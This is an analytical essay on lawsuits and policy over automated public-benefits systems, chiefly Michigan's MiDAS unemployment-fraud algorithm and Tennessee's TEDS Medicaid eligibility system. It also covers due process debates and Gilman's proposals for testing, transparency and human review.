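The agency's director, Sharon Moffett-Massey, turned off automatic fraud findings in August 2015. Gilman attributes this to pressure from the federal government, a lawsuit and the press. Moffett-Massey testified that her staff had warned her about strange results. The earliest letter in evidence from the US Department of Labor about the fraud findings dates from September, after the shutdown. In November the department reported that the agency's practices broke federal law in six ways. One was that its questionnaires and notices did not clearly state why the agency suspected someone of fraud.

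The United Auto Workers union, the Sugar Law Center and several accused people had already sued in April 2015. In *Zynda v. Arwood*, they sought changes to the system but no damages, and the case settled in February 2017. The state agreed to have a person review every fraud allegation, suspend collection of debts the automated system had created, and re-examine its past findings. It also promised to notify people of accusations and give them time to respond. According to WKAR's *Michigan settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud cases* (2017), the state said the settlement put in writing practices it had followed since 2015. Even so, the settlement made those practices harder to abandon, and the re-examination gave some people, including Davison, another chance to appeal.

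That year Michigan also passed a law against fraud findings based solely on discrepancies a computer had identified. Gilman reports that the state refunded $20.8 million and dropped criminal charges against 186 people. In another lawsuit, still under way according to her 2026 article, claimants allege that the agency broke the *Zynda* agreement by improperly freezing benefits and demanding repayment.

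In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, a class action filed in state court in 2015, the plaintiffs sought damages, saying the agency had taken their wages and tax refunds without the due process that Michigan's constitution guarantees. In July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court held that they could seek damages from the state, as the business association SBAM reported in its newsletter. The ruling let claimants pursue compensation without proving that any individual official was at fault.

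The state settled for $20 million, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024. Bridge Michigan reported that more than 3,000 people stood to receive a share. That is at most about $6,700 each on average, before any legal fees. Carr says they would get back more than the agency had taken from them. MIRS News' *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024) quotes the judge calling it "a 100 percent settlement or better" for those the lawyers could represent. Most of the accused were not in that group. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court had limited the class according to when the state first took a person's money, so many people whose losses began earlier got nothing from this settlement, even if they had been falsely accused.

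### When did the plaintiffs lose their property?

The federal case, *Cahoo*, began in 2017 with claims against agency officials and three contractors. In 2019 the Sixth Circuit let the due process claims proceed but dismissed claims of discrimination and unlawful seizure. It held that the officials did not have qualified immunity at that stage, because any reasonable official would have known that the state must offer a hearing before stopping someone's benefits. The judges also remarked that "MiDAS did not create itself" and refused to let the officials blame the computer.

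Four years later the same court voted two to one to grant immunity to the two officials still in the case, Moffett-Massey and Geskey. By then Lawson had refused to let the case proceed as a class action, because each person's claim depended on whether she had received notice. Only four plaintiffs remained, and the evidence showed that none of them had been receiving benefits when the agency accused her. The state took their money or refused them new benefits months or years later.

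Chief Judge Jeffrey Sutton therefore treated the case as a dispute over collecting past payments. In his view, the plaintiffs lost no property when the agency found fraud, because they still had thirty days to protest and then several levels of appeal. *Goldberg* concerned people whose payments stopped before a hearing, and the plaintiffs had found no precedent condemning forms like these where the loss came later. Sutton added that he would have ruled the same way if employees had done all the work by hand.

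Batchelder thought the loss came with the fraud finding. In the notice, the agency told the recipient that she was disqualified and owed a penalty, and offered a way to reverse that decision, which suggests it had already been made. On this view, the questionnaire was the only process the plaintiffs got beforehand, and a jury could find it inadequate. Her reading fits the notices better. Sutton's reading has some support because, according to the notices, the decision would become final only after thirty days, but those days are little help to someone who never sees the notice. The majority set aside the delivery problems because nobody had linked them to the two supervisors.

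The ruling is a serious setback for anyone who wants damages from officials over a fraud algorithm, since such software often looks for old overpayments. But the majority expressly declined to decide whether the questionnaires and notices violated due process, and Sutton wrote that it made no sense to let a program make findings about a person's intent or to spread income across a quarter. The ruling also does not rule out claims like those in *Elder*, where Arkansas cut off care while appeals were pending, a situation much closer to *Goldberg*.

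### Suing the companies behind MiDAS

Gilman worries that due process binds only the government while private companies increasingly run its fraud detection. A plaintiff who sues a company over a constitutional violation must show state action, meaning the law can attribute the company's conduct to the government. CSG managed the MiDAS project, and FAST Enterprises configured the software. Both argued that they were ordinary contractors and that the agency had made the rules.

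Lawson rejected the argument in 2018 based on the complaint, and again in 2022 after reviewing the evidence. He accepted that a company does not become a state actor merely because it depends on public contracts. But employees of both firms worked alongside agency staff, used state email addresses and answered to a state manager, so he held that the companies were "entwined" with the agency. This reasoning helps people harmed by a custom-built system, but it would be harder to apply to a vendor that sells a finished product and has little contact with the agency.

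The companies also lacked the qualified immunity that protected the officials, but they could argue that they had relied in good faith on existing law. FAST made that argument, saying that nothing had prohibited automatic findings. Lawson answered that Michigan law already required the agency to appoint "representatives" to examine claims, and a computer program plainly was not one.

The contractors therefore remained defendants after the officials had left the lawsuit. Muyskens (2024) reported in *Contractors Settle Unemployment Fraud Algorithm Lawsuit* that the plaintiffs dropped the case in January 2024 after settling. Gilman puts the payments at $120,000 from one company and $60,000 from the other. The total is less than half a percent of what MiDAS cost, so it is unlikely to deter other vendors. No jury decided whether either company had violated the Constitution, and Lawson's state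 action ruling does not bind other courts.

### Repayment before an appeal

A later $55 million settlement concerns different events. In *Saunders v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, filed in 2022, workers objected that the agency had made them repay pandemic-era benefits before it resolved their protests and appeals. Gilman describes the repayments as for alleged fraud, but the agency's *What you need to know about the UIA overpayment lawsuit settlement* (2024) refers more broadly to workers who believed the agency had wrongly asked them to repay. The settlement had preliminary approval by April 2024, and Gilman lists it as awaiting approval a year later.

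*Saunders* suggests that an agency can stop making automatic fraud findings and still take people's money before giving them a hearing, though it doesn't add to the evidence about MiDAS's accuracy. Michigan has since hired the consulting firm Deloitte to build a replacement computer system, which Carr says the agency planned to have running by 2025.

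## Are notice and a hearing enough?

By 2026 Gilman had concluded that people accused or cut off by software need notice and a hearing, but that these will not fix a badly designed system. The 2020 guide encouraged poverty lawyers to use due process to examine how automated systems work. *Code and Consequences*, which concentrates on fraud detection, says that courts shaped due process to restrain human officials and that it "is not sufficient on its own to govern the automated state". Gilman still considers it essential that people can contest a decision before a human adjudicator, but she now also wants systems to meet legal standards before agencies use them.

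### Why a hearing leaves the software in place

People harmed by MiDAS waited almost a decade for compensation, and Gilman considers such delays normal in lawsuits over algorithms. Most claimants don't find a lawyer, and those who do usually depend on a legal aid office with many other urgent cases. The agency may continue the disputed practice while the case and any appeals are pending.

Many people accused of food stamp fraud never have a hearing. They can waive it, which normally means accepting the penalty. Gilman cites a 2022 study by the Colorado Center on Law and Policy that found waiver rates of 44.8 percent nationally and 67 percent in Colorado. She links waivers to the shortage of lawyers. The rates alone don't prove this, since some people presumably waive because they did commit fraud. But if two-thirds of the accused give up their hearings, a state can't rely on hearings as its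 main way to find false accusations.

The same study found that even when hearings took place, Colorado's judges did not require clear and convincing evidence that a person meant to deceive, as they were supposed to. They accepted evidence as weak as a signature on a sixteen-page application full of technical questions. Disclosing how the automated system worked would not have helped those claimants much, because the judges were presuming intent.

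Even a claimant who wins may get only her own benefits back, or a clearer notice. Arkansas lost in court over notice-and-comment rulemaking and later resumed using the same algorithm. Idaho is a partial exception because a judge ruled against the tool itself, but the state was slow to replace it.

### The dispute over individual hearings

Legal scholars disagree about how much to expect from hearings. In an ordinary hearing, the claimant and the agency each argue a case and the official decides between them. To adapt due process to software, Citron proposed partly replacing this process with an inquisitorial model of quality control, in which finding faults would depend less on what each claimant could prove. Her remedies include releasing source code and teaching judges that computers make mistakes.

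Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, puts more weight on design. According to Gilman, he argues that a hearing officer is unlikely to spot an error that comes from the training data, the choice of algorithm or the outcome the model predicts. Suppose an agency trains a model on past fraud accusations, many of them false. The model will learn to predict whom the agency accuses rather than who commits fraud. An officer who sees only one person's score can't notice this, but someone comparing thousands of cases might. Huq therefore prefers better design at the start and, where that fails, lawsuits that challenge the whole system.

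System-wide lawsuits are difficult too. The MiDAS plaintiffs in federal court, for example, could not proceed as a class. Someone also has to notice the problem before anyone can sue. Gilman reports that in Michigan, the Netherlands and Australia, the role of software in false fraud accusations emerged only as more and more people went to lawyers, elected representatives and journalists. In *Recommendations for Government Development and Use of Advanced Automated Systems*, Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) see a similar benefit in letting people challenge decisions, because their challenges can reveal errors that affect everyone. For this to work, an agency would have to collect and study the results of its appeals.

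Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban defend an individual right to contest AI decisions by governments and companies, partly because it respects human dignity. Gilman agrees about the right but thinks they have an "overly rosy view" of what happens in hearings. She cites Lucie White's account of one welfare recipient's hearing, which describes how hearings can strip people of dignity. Gilman also cites research suggesting that people accept algorithmic decisions more readily when they have some chance to influence them. That research measures how fair a procedure seems, but a hearing that seems fair can still reach the wrong result.

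Cary Coglianese and David Lehr are more confident in existing law. In *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance* (2019), they accept that machine learning is hard to explain intuitively but argue that the law still allows governments to use it responsibly. They think an agency can meet its duty to give reasons by explaining an algorithm's purpose, design and basic functioning. That might be enough to defend a general policy but probably not a letter ending someone's benefits, because the courts in Indiana and Idaho wanted the reasons for the individual decision. If judges apply the same rule to machine learning, an agency that can't extract those reasons from a model can't lawfully use it to cut benefits. Existing law would then come close to Gilman's proposal that agencies should not use tools too complicated to explain.

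### What the plaintiffs won in Tennessee

*A.M.C. v. Smith*, a recent Medicaid case, shows how far a court may go when software and the procedures around it both fail. In March 2019 Tennessee's programme, TennCare, which covers about 1.7 million people, introduced a computer system called TEDS to decide who remained eligible. People who had lost coverage sued in 2020, and after a five-day trial Judge Waverly Crenshaw ruled in August 2024 that the state had violated the Constitution, the Medicaid Act and the Americans with Disabilities Act. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee's *Memorandum Opinion* (2024) lists ten of fifteen issues as decided at least partly for the plaintiffs, but its reasoning rejects one of those ten, so they won nine at least partly.

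Tennessee has more than forty categories of Medicaid eligibility. Some are for disabled people who lost Supplemental Security Income, a federal cash benefit, when their other Social Security payments began or rose. These categories disregard some or all of that other income, so a person can qualify in one of them and exceed the income limit in another category. TennCare didn't properly load the data markers for two of the categories until April 2023. TEDS put one plaintiff, Mr. Hill, in the wrong category and then found his income too high.

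The state argued that TEDS checked every category because it was programmed to, and blamed the mistakes on workers, bad data and other defects. Crenshaw replied that software errors and staff errors were both TennCare's. He found that the agency had known about the faults and been slow to fix them.

Crenshaw treated the failure to screen for every category as a question of fact, then held that it violated the Americans with Disabilities Act. His due process rulings concerned notices and appeals, although the Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Federal Judge in Tennessee Sides with Individuals Terminated from Medicaid* (2024) describes proper screening as a constitutional requirement too. The case therefore adds less than it might seem to the Idaho ruling on unreliable software. Challenging a similar fault that affected only people without disabilities would require a different legal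 argument.

TennCare told people in its notices that it had used the facts it had to check whether they qualified for any of its coverage groups. This was untrue for people in the categories TEDS couldn't reliably assess. Until December 2022, the notices cited only a 95-page chapter of rules as the legal authority for ending coverage. TennCare said that a plain-English explanation made up for this, but Crenshaw held that due process required the notices to cite the specific rule as well. He didn't require the state to explain why a person didn't qualify under each of the forty-odd categories, because the plaintiffs had offered no argument for it.

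Some people who appealed got no hearing. TennCare closed appeals that it thought raised no "valid factual dispute". It defended this policy as a way to screen out complaints about the law itself. One mother, Ms. Turner, said she had never received a letter asking for information and that two of her children should have coverage like the rest of the family. TennCare closed the appeals over both children. Crenshaw held that Turner was disputing how the agency had applied the law to her family, which entitled her to a hearing, and that the policy as enforced violated due process.

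TennCare's written rules also allowed late appeals for good cause, such as circumstances outside a person's control. In practice, TennCare refused people who said a notice had never arrived unless they or its own records could support the claim. Crenshaw found that this too violated due process, which "simply requires that TennCare fairly apply the policies it keeps". He wrote that due process did not oblige TennCare to have a good cause policy, so the state could presumably avoid this problem by adopting a stricter rule.

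The plaintiffs had asked the court to restore coverage until the state could check eligibility properly. The August ruling decided only that the state was liable. According to the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee's *Agreed Order Granting Motion to Alter or Amend the Judgment* (2024), the ruling was not final and could not be appealed, and a final judgment would have to wait for mediation. More than four years after suing, the plaintiffs had proved their case but had no order restoring anyone's coverage. Crenshaw wrote that people shouldn't need "luck, perseverance, or zealous lawyering" to get benefits they are owed, and noted that the named plaintiffs had all three.

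### A larger remedy in Florida

A federal court in Florida has ordered much broader relief. In March 2026 it refused to pause an injunction requiring the state to restore family Medicaid to more than a million people, though it extended the deadlines (Steele, 2026, *Fla. Court Won't Pause Restoration Of Medicaid Benefits*). The injunction appears to come from *Chianne D.*, a class action filed in 2023 by people who said Florida's notices didn't explain why their coverage was ending.

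An order on that scale weakens the objection that procedural rights help only people who find a lawyer. It could also give a state a strong financial reason to write better notices, since the state may have to pay for the coverage of everyone who received a bad one. But anyone the state later finds ineligible would lose the restored coverage, and a decision can still be wrong when the notice explains it clearly.

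### Are human caseworkers any better?

Supporters of automation can fairly reply that caseworkers are inconsistent and make mistakes too. In an example from the Tennessee trial, the mother of Patrick Guytan, a disabled enrollee, told TennCare in writing that he qualified and attached his approved care plan. A worker looked for a marker in the usual place in TEDS, didn't find it, and ignored what she had sent. Gilman also quotes a former caseworker who said that staff could be penalised for approving too much but faced no consequences for wrongly refusing benefits. That incentive didn't come from the software and would remain without it.

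Gilman answers that a biased caseworker can affect only a limited number of people, while a faulty program repeats its error across the whole caseload. She adds that the law can make a human official explain a decision, which gives the claimant something to dispute even if the explanation is insincere.

Her argument about scale also favours software in one way, because one correction can fix every future case. Retraining hundreds of caseworkers is slower and less certain. Tennessee took four years to make its correction, though, so the advantage depends on an agency that looks for errors and acts on them. The rise in Colorado's food stamp errors followed one troubled launch, so it doesn't show how a well-tested system would compare with experienced staff.

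### Gilman's proposals for better design

Gilman would begin by keeping the word "fraud" out of cases about possible overpayments until a human adjudicator finds that the person acted with intent. This matters because MiDAS turned missing replies into findings of dishonesty. But her suggested standard of proof, a preponderance of the evidence, is oddly low, since it requires only that intent be more likely than not. The Colorado hearings were supposed to apply the stricter clear and convincing standard, so her rule would make fraud easier to prove in food stamp cases.

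She also wants agencies to test systems before using them on claimants. Testing is especially important for fraud detection because fraud by claimants is uncommon. Take an invented group of 100,000 claims, of which 1 percent are fraudulent, and a program that catches 90 percent of the fraud and wrongly flags 5 percent of the honest claims:

- It correctly flags 900 of the 1,000 fraudulent claims.
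- It wrongly flags 4,950 of the 99,000 honest claims.
- About 85 percent of its 5,850 accusations are therefore false.

A vendor could truthfully advertise this program as 95 percent accurate, because it classifies 94,950 of the 100,000 claims correctly. Actual fraud may be much rarer than 1 percent. Gilman reports that when the Social Security Administration began using AI to check claims made by phone, it found only two out of 110,000 with a high probability of fraud.

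For this reason, an overall accuracy figure is of little use to the public. Gilman would require agencies and vendors to publish false positives and false negatives, the basis of accusations, and the results of appeals, including differences by race, age and disability. At present, an agency may have nothing to publish. The District of Columbia bought a fraud detection system from Thomson Reuters and, when asked for records, had no documents about testing the system's accuracy.

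Gilman also proposes "rules as code", in which governments draft laws in a form that computers can apply directly. This could prevent coding mistakes like Colorado's. It would have helped less in Tennessee, where the state could point to correct rules and the main problem was missing or unreliable data. Tests there would have needed real enrollees' records, including those of people in the small, unusual categories.

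Gilman wants legislatures to set binding standards for accuracy, discrimination, transparency and security that both regulators and claimants could enforce. Indiana's contract with IBM expressly denied claimants any right to enforce its terms, even though they were the ones harmed when the system failed. She would also let agencies cancel a poorly performing system without penalty and fine vendors whose accusations turn out to be wrong. She doesn't address the risk that, because the fines would go to the state, an agency that insisted on a bad rule could collect money when its vendor followed it.

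Claimants and community groups would help choose what triggers an investigation. Some unemployment systems treat several applications from one address as suspicious, although homeless people may use a shelter's address and some families have several generations in one home. People who know this could warn designers before the system accuses anyone. They could also debate how many false accusations are acceptable to catch more fraud, a question Gilman rightly treats as a policy choice.

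Finally, a person would decide every possible overpayment case, even when software flagged it. Gilman wants these reviewers trained to recognise automation bias and the habit of following a computer only when it confirms what they already believe. Training wouldn't have been enough in Michigan, where staff had to follow the same decision rules as the software. Reviewers also need the power to reject the software's answer and the time to read what the claimant sends.

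### Who has to follow such rules?

The federal government has adopted several similar safeguards for its own agencies. Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, assess its effects, monitor it, train its operators, and give people affected by its decisions a way to appeal. Agencies can waive these requirements in some circumstances. The memorandum covers the Social Security Administration but not the state offices that run Medicaid, food stamps and unemployment insurance. Its definition of AI also leaves out systems that only follow rules written by people, which would exclude much of the software that caused harm in Colorado and Michigan.

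New York's LOADinG Act, signed by Governor Kathy Hochul in December 2024, originally barred state agencies from using automated systems to deliver public assistance without meaningful human review, and required regular impact assessments. Amendments in early 2025 shifted the law towards an inventory of the state's AI systems, disclosure of tools used in employment decisions, and protections for public employees. An inventory can help a lawyer discover that a system exists, but it doesn't require the system to be accurate or give a claimant a new way to challenge it.
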